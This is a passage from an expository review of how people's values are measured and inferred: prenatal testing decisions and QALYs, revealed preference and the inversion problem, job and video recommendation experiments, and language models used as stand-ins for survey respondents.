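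Ali and colleagues found that six of their ten participants treated a missed cancer as six or seven times as bad as a false alarm. Two put it at about 31 times and two at only about twice, so the participants' thresholds ranged from 3% to 36% for the same disease and model. The fitted ratios predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's choices in 15 further comparisons. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not compare the ratios with a simpler method, and a rough guess of ten to one might have predicted many of the same choices. The participants were also all in their twenties and had been to college.

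*How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) objects to showing people abstract tables of error counts that a real system might never produce, and favors showing them predictions on typical cases. Hiranandani and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using only counts that some classifier could achieve. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) extends the approach to costs and rewards that the error counts leave out. These papers don't settle who should answer the questions. In the original paper's example a doctor answers them, even though it is the patient who has the biopsy or the missed cancer.

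### What pregnant women said about the two risks

For decades American doctors offered amniocentesis mainly to women aged 35 and over, partly because at about that age the chance of a fetus with Down syndrome matched the chance that the procedure would cause a miscarriage. That rule is right only if the two outcomes are equally bad. In *Procedure-related miscarriages and Down syndrome-affected births*, Kuppermann and colleagues (2000) asked pregnant women whether they considered them equally bad.

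The researchers recruited 534 women of varied ages, ethnic groups and incomes from clinics across the San Francisco Bay area. Each woman used both time trade-off and standard gamble to value a miscarriage caused by the procedure and the birth of a child with Down syndrome. The researchers then subtracted the value of the birth from the value of the miscarriage, so a positive difference means that the woman preferred the miscarriage.

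| | Mean difference | Median difference |
|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Standard gamble | 0.11 | 0.02 |

By both methods, the women on average rated the affected birth as worse, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the standard gamble, half the women had a difference of 0.02 or less, so a minority with strong feelings must have pulled the mean up to 0.11. The women's preferences varied widely and were related to their attitudes to miscarriage, Down syndrome and testing.

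Taken literally, a difference of 0.11 means that the average woman would accept a risk of her own death 11 percentage points higher to avoid the birth than to avoid the miscarriage. It is hard to believe that many women would act on that, so the direction and spread of these answers are more trustworthy than their size.

*Preference assessment of prenatal diagnosis for Down syndrome*, a smaller survey of 186 women, found a similar spread. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, miscarriage had a mean utility of 0.76, with a large standard deviation of 0.31. The value of an affected birth fell from 0.78 when the interviewer said the condition would be mild to 0.65 when the interviewer said it would be severe.

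These results weaken the case for the equal-risk rule in two ways. If women on average mind the miscarriage less, the rule withholds the test from many younger women who would benefit from it by their own values. Because women differ so much, a cut-off moved to suit the average would still be wrong for many of them.

The rule for the ultrasound case, p × b > m/300, shows how much the differences matter. At a risk (p) of 1 in 20, a woman should have the test if losing the pregnancy (m) would be less than 15 times as bad for her as learning of an affected fetus would be good (b). A woman for whom m is twice b should have the test at any risk above 1 in 150, while a woman for whom m is 30 times b should have it only if her risk exceeds 1 in 10.

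A clinic could find the ratio by asking each woman for the lowest chance of Down syndrome at which she would accept the needle test, and multiplying her answer by 300. The survey scores can't replace this question, because a woman who would continue the pregnancy whatever the result may dread an affected birth but place little value on knowing about it in advance.

### Reassurance, and a trial of asking

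The rule p × b > m/300 leaves out the value of being reassured by good news. *Cost utility of prenatal diagnosis and the risk-based threshold* (2004) included it, and it mattered a great deal. The analysis used utilities from 534 pregnant women, presumably the same ones, and counted benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A QALY is a year of life multiplied by its utility, so ten years at a utility of 0.7 count as seven QALYs. Compared with no diagnostic test, amniocentesis cost less than $15,000 per QALY gained for women of every age and risk level. According to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Amniocentesis/CVS cost-effective even for women under age 35 or at low risk*, the researchers would have judged it poor value above $50,000 per QALY.

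It may seem odd that the risk hardly mattered. If r is the value of reassurance when the fetus is unaffected, the test is worth having when

p × b + (1 − p) × r > m/300

At a risk of 1 in 1,000 the first term almost vanishes and the second is nearly the whole of r. A woman who values reassurance at just over 1/300 of the harm of a miscarriage should have the test even then. For any individual, the analysis found, value for money depended on her need for reassurance and, to a lesser extent, on how she felt about miscarriage. (Blood tests for fetal DNA, which arrived later, give much of the same reassurance without a needle, so the 2004 figure is probably too favourable to amniocentesis now.)

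The 2004 analysis recommended offering a diagnostic test to every pregnant woman. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists now recommends offering prenatal genetic testing regardless of risk (Grafft, Dwyer and Pineros-Leano, 2022, *Latinx individuals' knowledge of, preferences for, and experiences with prenatal genetic testing*). One might have expected many more invasive tests as a result.

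A randomised trial by Kuppermann, Pena and colleagues (2014), *Effect of Enhanced Information, Values Clarification, and Removal of Financial Barriers*, found the opposite. It gave 357 women an interactive computer guide and free tests, while 353 had usual care. The guide, which took 45 to 60 minutes, described Down syndrome over a lifetime and gave each woman the risk for her age. It then asked about her values in three steps: whether she wanted any test, whether to start with screening or go straight to a diagnostic test, and which tests to have. Finally, it highlighted the plan that best fitted her answers.

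Of the women with the guide, 5.9% had an invasive test, compared with 12.3% of the others. Cost cannot explain their lower rate, because their tests were free. They also knew more. For example, 73.8% knew roughly what the miscarriage risk of amniocentesis was, compared with 59.0% of the others. But they felt no less conflicted about the decision and regretted it no less later.

The trial tested information, questions about values and free tests as a package, so it cannot show how much the questions contributed. Having fewer tests also doesn't necessarily mean making better decisions. The closest evidence on decision quality is that 75% of the women with complete records followed the plan the guide had highlighted, but how often the women without a guide acted on their values is unknown. The guide pointed 18.1% of its users towards having no test. According to MPR News' *More women skip prenatal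 tests over risk worries*, Kuppermann's team already knew that many women did not realise they could refuse screening.

### Asking fewer questions

A clinic cannot spend an hour on every decision, and eliciting a full set of utilities takes even longer. In *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (1998) used a simplified model of prenatal testing that still had 22 possible outcomes, each needing its own standard gamble. They tried to avoid asking most of these questions by using answers from women who had been asked before.

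The researchers started from the complete utilities of 55 women, which Kuppermann had collected, and sorted the women into clusters. They counted two women as close if following the best plan for one would reduce the other's expected utility only slightly. Grouping women by how similar their numbers looked would have given as much weight to outcomes that almost never happen as to common ones. Of the 18 plans the model allowed, only four were best for anyone in the group.

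A new patient then answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether one outcome is better than another, until her answers place her in a cluster. This took at most six questions for a teenager and five for a 45-year-old. The error was larger at 45, probably because Down syndrome and miscarriage both weigh more heavily in the decision at that age and small differences in utility change the best plan. The database is also small, with only 55 women, and a woman whose values none of them shared would get a plan suited to someone else's values.

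Another way to ask fewer questions is to assume that utility is a weighted sum. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, which is about allocating donor hearts. Earlier researchers had usually asked people which of two patients should get an organ. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends, so they asked which of two sets of results for the whole system was better, comparing measures such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplant and equity.

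Each answer rules out some of the possible weights. If two goals have weights w and 1 − w, a person who prefers four extra points on the first to six on the second must have 4w > 6(1 − w), so w is above 0.6. The next question can split the remaining range. The same method works with more goals, and participants needed about 40 questions each on average. Measured by their pooled utilities, the current American policy achieves 66% of what the best policy could have achieved with hindsight, and the researchers' policy achieves 95%. The 95% figure is only as reliable as the utilities, because the researchers optimised their policy for them.

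Some assumption like this is unavoidable. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if people's utilities could take any form in which more of each goal is never worse, the information needed to find the best compromise, even between two people, could grow exponentially with the number of goals. But a weighted sum would have been a bad choice for the pregnant women, because the value of a future pregnancy depends on the rest of the outcome. Chajewska and colleagues point out that a woman who has miscarried will generally want to be able to conceive again, while one who has just had a baby may not.

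### Language models as interviewers and stand-ins

A language model can interview thousands of people at once, or answer in their place. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a model interview 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten open questions about their lives and several follow-ups. The participants then responded to 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, and a second model, GPT-5, tried to predict their responses from the transcripts.

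With the interview transcripts, the model predicted people's choices correctly 40.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% without any information about the person and 40.7% for always guessing the most common answer. A stronger model would probably not have helped much, because for 85% of the errors an audit found nothing in the transcript that pointed to the person's choice over the alternatives. The interviews did make it easier to guess people's personality types, because they had drawn out what people were like rather than how they would trade one value against another.

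Questions about actual trade-offs may work better. In Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues' *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, GPT-4 correctly predicted 75.5% of choices between donor kidneys after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient, and 80.0% after seeing five. But the patients were synthetic, generated from a statistical model of real patients' choices, and real people are usually less consistent than such a model.

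Language models are fairly good stand-ins for the average person. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to read pairs of life stories and say which life they would prefer. The stories varied in attributes such as income, age at death and hardship at work. The researchers estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs, and that its implied dollar values for longevity and for avoiding hardship were within 50% of the human ones. The human results were unpublished at the time, so the model could not have memorised them.

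An error of up to 50% would be tolerable in a first estimate of a threshold, but dangerous for decisions close to that threshold. A larger problem is that averages hide the variation that mattered so much in the prenatal studies. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes 14,000 synthetic respondents, each built from the characteristics of a real participant in the European Social Survey. Their answers varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the real people, because the models relied on a few cues. The results did not support using such respondents in place of individuals.

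Models' answers can also be inconsistent. If a model predicts that someone would pay $900 for one laptop and $700 for another, it should also predict that they would pay $200 to swap the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran checks of this kind in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. In the heart study, language models given each participant's answers and written explanations were no more accurate than the fitted weights. For now, a model looks useful for drafting questions and making a first guess at people's average preferences, but a woman deciding about amniocentesis still has to be asked about her own.

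### Preferences that the question creates

Psychologists and economists have long suspected, with substantial evidence, that people often have no settled value to report and construct one from whatever is prominent in the question. The pregnant women's median difference was 0.06 by one method and 0.02 by the other. Attema, Krol and colleagues (2017), in *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach*, used three procedures to find what people would pay for better health and got considerably different results.

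Asking people what outcomes are worth to them is pointless if the method of asking determines the whole answer. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, give a reason to think it does not. They had people value three health states by standard gamble and time trade-off, and the two methods gave different values, as they usually do. They then measured how strongly each person disliked losses, how far each misjudged probabilities, and how each valued extra years of life. After they corrected for all three, the differences between the methods were no longer significant for any of the health states. At least part of the inconsistency therefore comes from known distortions that researchers can measure, though measuring them lengthens an already long interview.

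An easier precaution is to ask in two ways and check whether the answers lead to different actions. The woman for whom m is twice b should have the test at 1 in 20 even if the true ratio is five times as high. If she had put the ratio at 12, an error of a third would reverse the decision, and she would need more time and another conversation.

### The dispute over quality-adjusted life years

Disability-rights advocates also object that QALYs give less value to extending a disabled person's life. Suppose a treatment would give two people ten more years of life, and one of them has a disability with a utility of 0.7. The treatment yields seven QALYs for that person and ten for the other. A health system that pays up to $50,000 per QALY would spend up to $350,000 to save the disabled person and up to $500,000 to save the other. Keeping someone alive even counts as a loss if their health state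 has a negative utility, as the worst state in the British scoring system does.

The advocates also ask whose values these are. The British figures come from the general public, and people who live with a disability often rate their lives higher than outsiders do. In *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, members of the public put values on written descriptions of a painful blistering skin disease. They had to imagine the disease, and may have pictured the shock of getting it more vividly than years of living with it.

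American law restricts the use of QALYs for this reason. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, from deciding what it covers or pays using a threshold based on QALYs or any similar measure that discounts a life because of disability. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices, but bars it from using research in a way that treats extending a disabled, elderly or terminally ill person's life as worth less than extending another person's. Neither law stops researchers from calculating QALYs.

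Health economists reply that the same arithmetic favours disabled people when a treatment improves life instead of prolonging it. Relieving a condition with a utility of 0.7 for ten years gains three QALYs, but would count for nothing if only added years were measured. They add that a health system with a fixed budget has to compare treatments somehow, and that without a published measure it will do so in ways the public can't see. Some propose a compromise that credits every added year of life equally, whatever the patient's disability, and still counts improvements in quality. But under this compromise, a drug that adds ten healthy years scores the same as one that adds ten years in severe pain.

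The compromise answers the advocates' main complaint, and its drawback seems acceptable when a public body decides whose life to extend. The complaint has much less force when one person weighs outcomes for herself. A pregnant woman who uses her own values to decide about a test is not ranking anyone else's claim to treatment. The 2004 cost-utility analysis is harder to classify because it used women's answers to judge a policy for everyone. One of the outcomes the women put a value on was the birth of a person with Down syndrome, and the analysis did not count that person's own view of that life.

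## Inferring what people value from what they do

A driver who pays a toll to save 20 minutes reveals something about what her time is worth to her. Economists call a value inferred from choices a revealed preference. Compared with interview answers, choices are cheap to collect, and shops and websites already record them in enormous numbers. People also have to live with the consequences of their choices, which gives them a reason to choose carefully. But a choice can have many causes other than what the person values.

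### A traveller's value of time

Economists usually start from the random utility model, which assumes that people choose the option with the highest utility but that an analyst can observe only part of what goes into it. For a driver choosing a route, a simple version is

U = −a × minutes − b × euros + ε

Here a and b are the weights the driver puts on time and money, and ε stands for everything the analyst cannot see, such as nervousness on motorways or a shop on the way.

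Suppose a toll road saves m minutes and costs t euros compared with the free road. The observable difference in utility is a × m − b × t. If the unobservable difference follows the logistic distribution, which looks much like the familiar bell curve, drivers' choices follow the same formula that analysts fit to discrete choice experiments, known as the logit model. Rearranging it and taking logarithms gives something easier to work with:

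ln(share on toll road / share on free road) = a × m − b × t

Two invented observations are enough to find both weights. The toll road saves 20 minutes. At a toll of €3, 73% of drivers take it, and at €5 only 50% do. The logarithm of 73/27 is about 1 and the logarithm of 50/50 is 0, so

20a − 3b = 1

20a − 5b = 0

Subtracting the second line from the first gives b = 0.5, and a is then 0.125. A minute is worth a/b, or €0.25, which comes to €15 an hour. As a check, drivers split evenly when saving 20 minutes costs €5, which is also €15 an hour. The weights can now be used to forecast choices nobody has made yet. If a new bypass saved 10 minutes for €2, about 56% of drivers would use it.

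Knowing how much someone values their time can also improve recommendations. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, criticize apps for suggesting places without properly counting the cost of getting there. Suppose dinner across town is worth €20 to someone, but requires 40 minutes of driving and €3 for parking. If she values her time at €15 an hour, the trip costs her €13, so she gains €7. A café on her street that is worth €12 to her would be better, even if the restaurant has higher ratings.

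Uğurel and Yabe propose two rules for such a system. The first is to recommend an outing only when it is likely enough to be worth the travel. The second is to recommend it only when the person's expected regret, or how far the outing is expected to fall short of her best alternative, is small. The restaurant could pass the first rule and fail the second. Uğurel and Yabe tested both rules on simulated travellers, because on a real platform nobody can observe how the evening would have gone without the recommendation.

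### When choices reveal welfare

The €15 describes drivers' welfare only if they know about both roads and roughly how long each takes, and the analyst's formula includes everything that differs between the roads. If the toll road is calmer as well as faster but the formula contains only time and money, the estimated value of time will include some of the value of calm.

Prices should vary for reasons unrelated to the drivers. If the operator raises the toll at rush hour, when drivers are most hurried, they will seem to care less about money than they do, so the analyst will underestimate b and overestimate the value of time. The safest remedy is to vary the options at random.

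Choices also depend on income. A low earner who takes the free road may hate the delay as much as anyone but need the €5 for food. Uğurel and Yabe therefore let the value of time vary with income. This is a good way to forecast traffic, but a planner who used the same figures to decide where to build roads would favour richer areas.

Lastly, inferring people's values from their behaviour requires that they choose as they would on reflection. Uğurel and Yabe list some common reasons they do not: temptation, habit, dislike of losses, and settling for the first acceptable option when tired or busy. A commuter who drives the same two roads every week has had plenty of chances to find out which she prefers. Someone scrolling through videos in bed at one in the morning is in a much worse position to choose well, even though platforms record this behaviour in the greatest detail.

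### The inversion problem

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and reorders accordingly. It reliably restocks the milk. But the owner cannot resist Doritos and used to limit himself by buying only small bags. Because he finishes every bag, the pantry orders larger ones. Its predictions of what he will eat are excellent, but he ends up eating far more than he wants to.

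The goal is to work backwards from behaviour to a state of mind that the data do not contain, although the task looks like prediction. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this an inversion problem and compare it to sonar. A submarine commander needs the physics of sound in water to turn an echo's return time into a distance, and an analyst who has only clicks likewise needs some psychology to turn them into preferences.

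A small calculation shows why more data do not help. Suppose the log-odds that a user opens a post are the sum of how much she values it and how strongly it pulls at her attention. She values a friend's news at 1, and it has no pull. She values a piece of gossip at −1, meaning she would rather not see it, but its pull is 3. The totals are 1 and 2, so she opens the news 73% of the time and the gossip 88% of the time. Ranking posts by how likely she is to open them would put the gossip first, even if the predictions were perfect. Another million records would make the estimate of 88% more precise, but that figure would still fit a value of 2 and no pull just as well as a value of −1 and a pull of 3.

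Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a real example from an audit of Facebook. In the United States, the feed ranked posts by Black friends lower than posts by White friends for White users, and did the reverse for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. The pattern remained after the auditors accounted for how interested each user was in the content. When asked directly, users valued posts from both groups of friends about equally.

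The likely explanation is that people scroll through a feed almost automatically, and automatic behaviour is more likely to favour one's own group. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, where users choose more deliberately, showed no such pattern. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

Experts' behaviour raises the same problem. Software that reads X-rays usually learns from radiologists' diagnoses, and some studies suggest that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A model that predicts their diagnoses perfectly will reproduce the errors they make when tired.

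One remedy is to compare behaviours that take different amounts of thought. If people often click on something but rarely read it to the end, the click was probably an impulse. Another is to ask a small sample of users what they want and use their answers to interpret everyone else's behaviour. Both remedies help but don't solve the problem, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan know of no formal method that solves it. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, likewise attribute the failure to psychology and regard the technology as sophisticated and accurate.

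The argument depends on treating the preferences of a person's more deliberate self as the ones that count. Kleinberg and Mullainathan define preferences that way and concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. Their definition is reasonable, but it is still a value judgment. The pantry's owner did not want to give up Doritos altogether, so a system that followed only his most disciplined preferences would also have served him badly.

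### Which vacancy should a job seeker see first?

People's behaviour can mislead us about what they value even when they act sensibly. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) show this in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, using a job recommendation system they developed with France Travail, the French public employment service.

To a job seeker, a vacancy is a kind of lottery ticket. Let G be what she would gain by getting the job instead of continuing to search, and p the chance that an application succeeds. Applying costs her k in effort, and a rejection costs her a further R in discouragement. On average, an application brings her

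p × G − (1 − p) × R − k

which is the same as

p × [G + R − (k + R)/p]

The quantity in square brackets is the surplus, S. A small chance of success makes (k + R)/p large, so a job that someone is unlikely to get has to be very good to be worth pursuing.

The seeker also has tastes that are not in the system's data, such as wanting to work near her daughter's school. Bied and colleagues add them to S as a random term. She applies if the total is above zero, but the benefit to her is p times the total. Her applications therefore show whether each one was worth making, but give little evidence of how much she stood to gain.

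With the logistic distribution again, and with utility measured in units of how much these hidden tastes vary, the chance that she applies is

p_a = 1 / (1 + e^−S)

The system should rank vacancies by her average gain from seeing each one, counting zero for those she passes over. A slight increase in S benefits her only if she applies, so the average of the positive totals rises at the rate p_a. The function with that slope is ln(1 + e^S). Multiplying it by the chance of success gives the index:

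index = p × ln(1 + e^S)

Because 1 − p_a equals 1/(1 + e^S), the index can also be written as

index = p × [−ln(1 − p_a)]

The second form is more practical because an employment service can predict p_a and p from its records of applications and hires, without measuring utility directly.

Two invented vacancies show how simpler rankings fail. An attractive job is worth 3 to the seeker and an ordinary one 0.5. Applying subtracts 0.05, and rejection subtracts nothing more. The table lists the attractive job twice, with different chances of success.

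| | Attractive job, long shot | Attractive job, better odds | Ordinary job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from getting the job | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Chance of being hired after applying | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Surplus | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Chance that she applies | 62% | 88% | 50% |
| Chance that she applies and is hired | 1.2% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| Index | 0.019 | 0.106 | 0.069 |

When a job seeker is unlikely to get the attractive job, showing her the ordinary one does her more than three times as much good as showing her the attractive one. Ranking by utility still puts the attractive job first. So does ranking by likely applications, because she is more likely to apply for the attractive job despite her poor chances.

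If her chance of getting the attractive job rises to 5%, that job becomes the better one to show. Ranking by the chance of being hired still wrongly favours the ordinary job. Ranking by the chance that she both applies and is hired also puts the ordinary job slightly ahead, because it counts every hire as equally good.

### The two French experiments

Bied and colleagues started with two systems that resembled the extremes in this example. One scored vacancies by how well they matched the criteria job seekers gave when they registered, such as occupation, skills, distance and pay. The employment service set the weight of each criterion. The other system was a neural network trained on past hires.

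The hiring model and the job seekers' own criteria ranked vacancies very differently. Among job seekers in transport and logistics, who had 18,873 vacancies to choose from, the vacancy the hiring model ranked first came 2,027th on average by the seeker's own criteria. The vacancy that best matched those criteria came 4,403rd on average in the hiring model's ranking.

In March 2022 the researchers emailed 102,314 job seekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, and 18,947 took part. Each saw ten vacancies chosen by one of five randomly assigned methods: the two original systems and three mixtures of them. Participants rated their first two vacancies out of 10.

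The method with the highest average rating was a mixture that kept the half of the candidate vacancies with the best hiring scores, then ranked those by the seeker's criteria. It scored 0.24 points above the criteria alone, which averaged 4.2, and people clicked on its vacancies about 15% more often. Applications were rare under every method, and only three people in the experiment got a job from the recommendations, far too few to compare the methods.

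The researchers then built two new systems. One predicted applications. The other, Vadore.2, predicted hires but also used the predicted applications and the seeker's criteria as inputs, which brought it closer to the ideal index. In June 2023 they invited 150,000 people to a comparison of six systems, and 30,973 took part. People applied about twice as often for vacancies recommended by the two new systems as for vacancies chosen by the criteria alone. Differences in hires were again too small to establish.

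Across both experiments, people were more likely to apply when a vacancy matched their criteria and when their chance of getting it was higher, as the model assumes. An ordinary regression that ignored the random assignment made the effect of the chance of being hired look almost 40% smaller.

Bied and colleagues used the second experiment to estimate p and p_a for each vacancy, then calculated the index and worked out which ten vacancies would have been best for each person.

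| What the system ranked by | Average index, as a share of the best attainable |
|---|---|
| Match with the seeker's stated criteria | 24% |
| Predicted hires, original neural network | 63% |
| Predicted applications | 83% |
| Predicted hires, with applications and criteria as inputs (Vadore.2) | 91% |

Ranking by applications therefore lost 17% of the attainable benefit, and the best system tested lost 9%. Bied and colleagues call the loss from the inversion problem modest in this setting. The loss is probably limited partly because job seekers consider their chances before applying, so a system that imitates their applications avoids many vacancies they have little chance of getting.

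The combined chance of applying and being hired, which was misleading in the invented example, would have been an almost perfect guide here. This is because people applied for well under 1% of the vacancies they saw, and when p_a is that small, −ln(1 − p_a) is nearly equal to p_a. Bied and colleagues warn that ranking by applications could do much worse where recommendations influence applications more strongly.

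The percentages depend on a model that assumes people know their chances and apply when it is in their interest. It therefore does not test for impulse or misjudgment, the causes that worried Kleinberg and Mullainathan most. The model also treats each job seeker separately, although sending the same vacancy to hundreds of people would lower everyone's chances. Every participant received recommendations of some kind, so the experiments cannot show whether recommendations helped anyone find work.

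### Survey answers in Meta's video ranking

Video platforms have far more behaviour to learn from than an employment service does, but much less reason to think it reflects considered choices. In January 2026 Meta described a system for Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos, that uses a small survey to interpret behaviour on a huge scale.

Every day Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks one question about a video the user has just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for who was asked and who chose to respond, then converts them to yes or no.

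Any given user has answered the survey for almost none of the videos they might see. The main ranking model already makes predictions for every user and video, such as how likely the user is to like or share the video. Meta trained a small additional model to predict the survey answer from those predictions and some other features of the user and the video. This model estimates the probability of a "yes" for any user and video, even if the user has never answered a survey.

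That probability is one more input to the formula that produces the final ranking. Videos with a high score move up a little and those with a low score move down. Meta also uses the model earlier, when the system picks which videos to consider.

Meta compared the new model with the rules of thumb it had previously used to infer people's interests from their behaviour.

| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
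|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that users confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches that the system found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the test matched the user's interests. Predicting that no video matched would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rules. In every thousand videos, the rules correctly identified roughly 180 matches and wrongly flagged about 190 other videos. The survey model correctly identified about 260 matches and wrongly flagged about 150 other videos. That is a large improvement, and it also shows how badly the platform had understood what its users liked, despite having enormous amounts of data.

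In a live test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and Meta reports that people were more likely to keep coming back.

The change in ratings is good evidence that people saw more videos that they considered a match for their interests, but weaker evidence that they were better off. Someone can be very interested in a video and still wish she had gone to bed, and the ratings don't measure that regret. Higher engagement doesn't show that people were better off either, because they can also spend more time on things they would rather avoid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite randomised experiments in which people who left social media became happier.

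Meta's commercial interest also affects which question it asks. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and other Meta researchers, compared three questions in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. One was the question about interests, another was "Was this video worth your time?", and the third was how likely the user was to return to the platform for more posts like this one.

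The researchers favoured the third question because it best predicted whether people came back the next day. Users' answers to it had a correlation of 0.63 with their answers about whether videos were worth their time, where 1 is perfect agreement. That overlap is substantial, but people could still often expect to return for videos they do not think are worth watching. A platform that chooses its survey question by how well the answers predict return visits gets a better forecast of behaviour, but if return visits are partly a matter of habit, the inversion problem remains.

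### Engagement and stated preference on Twitter

Outside researchers can test whether engagement matches preference without needing a platform's permission, though only on a small scale. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on Twitter (now X) from February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order, without knowing which list each had come from, and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

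Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological list, by 0.18. The political tweets the algorithm chose were also much angrier. Across all topics, the tweets it chose expressed more hostility towards the other political side and left readers feeling worse about that side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking algorithm. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to what people said they wanted, at least for political tweets.

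Overall, ranking by engagement did about as well as showing the newest tweets first. That is disappointing given how much personal data it uses, but people did not dislike the resulting feed, which weakens the stronger claims about engagement.

A later audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), looked at broader values, such as tradition, caring for others and personal freedom. It compared the values that 715 American users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds in autumn 2024. On a scale from −1 to 1, the agreement between users' own values and those in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30. Their agreement with the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts was −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and the Republican figure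 was slightly positive in a repeat of the study.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that the problem is which behaviours the algorithm counts. The posts people liked or shared mostly agreed with their values. The posts they replied to agreed much less, and for Democrats slightly conflicted with their values, presumably because people often reply to argue. According to Twitter's published code, the algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A person who keeps arguing with posts she detests may therefore be shown more of them. This explanation fits the data, but Epstein and colleagues have not tested it experimentally, and their figures on individual behaviour come from only 961 actions by 149 people.

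If this is correct, platforms could reduce the problem without surveys by giving less weight to replies. This would put into practice Kleinberg and Mullainathan's suggestion that some behaviours are better evidence of preference than others.

Field experiments that change people's feeds give stronger evidence than audits. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) assigned 9,386 social media users to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, four of which aimed to reduce political polarisation. It combined behavioural records with repeated surveys. The alternative rankings had statistically significant effects on polarisation, positive experiences and time spent, and the researchers concluded that a platform can reduce polarisation without sacrificing engagement. This suggests that what is good for users conflicts less with what keeps them on a site than critics often assume.

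Another experiment shows how hard it can be to interpret engagement. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a short-video platform that wanted to discourage late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest. During the campaign week, users who got the campaign used the app 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall than users who did not. Their use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

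Luo and colleagues explain that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos because it had rarely shown them any. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the system then recommended more of them. Judged by revealed preference, these users got a feed that suited them better, but they were worse off by the standard of the campaign's purpose. The viewing records are consistent with both interpretations, so deciding between them would take other evidence, such as how people slept or what they thought of their own habits.

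### When stated preferences mislead

Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their words. As Milli and colleagues note, stated preferences may fail to predict what people do, and people may tailor their answers to what they think the researcher wants to hear. Answering also commits people to nothing, so they can ask for more documentaries and never watch one. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), by contrast, treats questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of users' true satisfaction, which comes close to the view that platforms should simply give people what they say they want.

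The French experiments include a case where stated preferences did badly. The system that relied on job seekers' declared criteria came last on the welfare index, and it also came last when the seekers themselves rated the vacancies. In the second experiment its vacancies averaged 4.9 out of 10, while those chosen by predicted applications averaged 5.7. What people had said they wanted when they registered was a worse guide to what they later said they liked than their behaviour was. (The employment service, and not the seekers, had decided how much each criterion should count, so some of the blame belongs to the weights.)

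Milli and colleagues found another drawback when they re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's own answers about what they wanted to see. The new list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. The list also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side as before.

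The Facebook audit found the reverse for race and religion, where people's deliberate answers were fairer than their clicks. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered preference. They also had only about 20 tweets per person to re-rank, half of them selected for engagement. A platform with thousands to choose from might find civil posts from political opponents that people would be glad to see.

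They then changed the method slightly so that when a person's answers left several tweets tied, the ones that weren't hostile to the other side came first. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The tie-breaking rule came from the researchers rather than the users' answers, and reflected the researchers' view of what is good for people who have to live with one another, including people who never see the feed.

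## Combining different people's values into one rule

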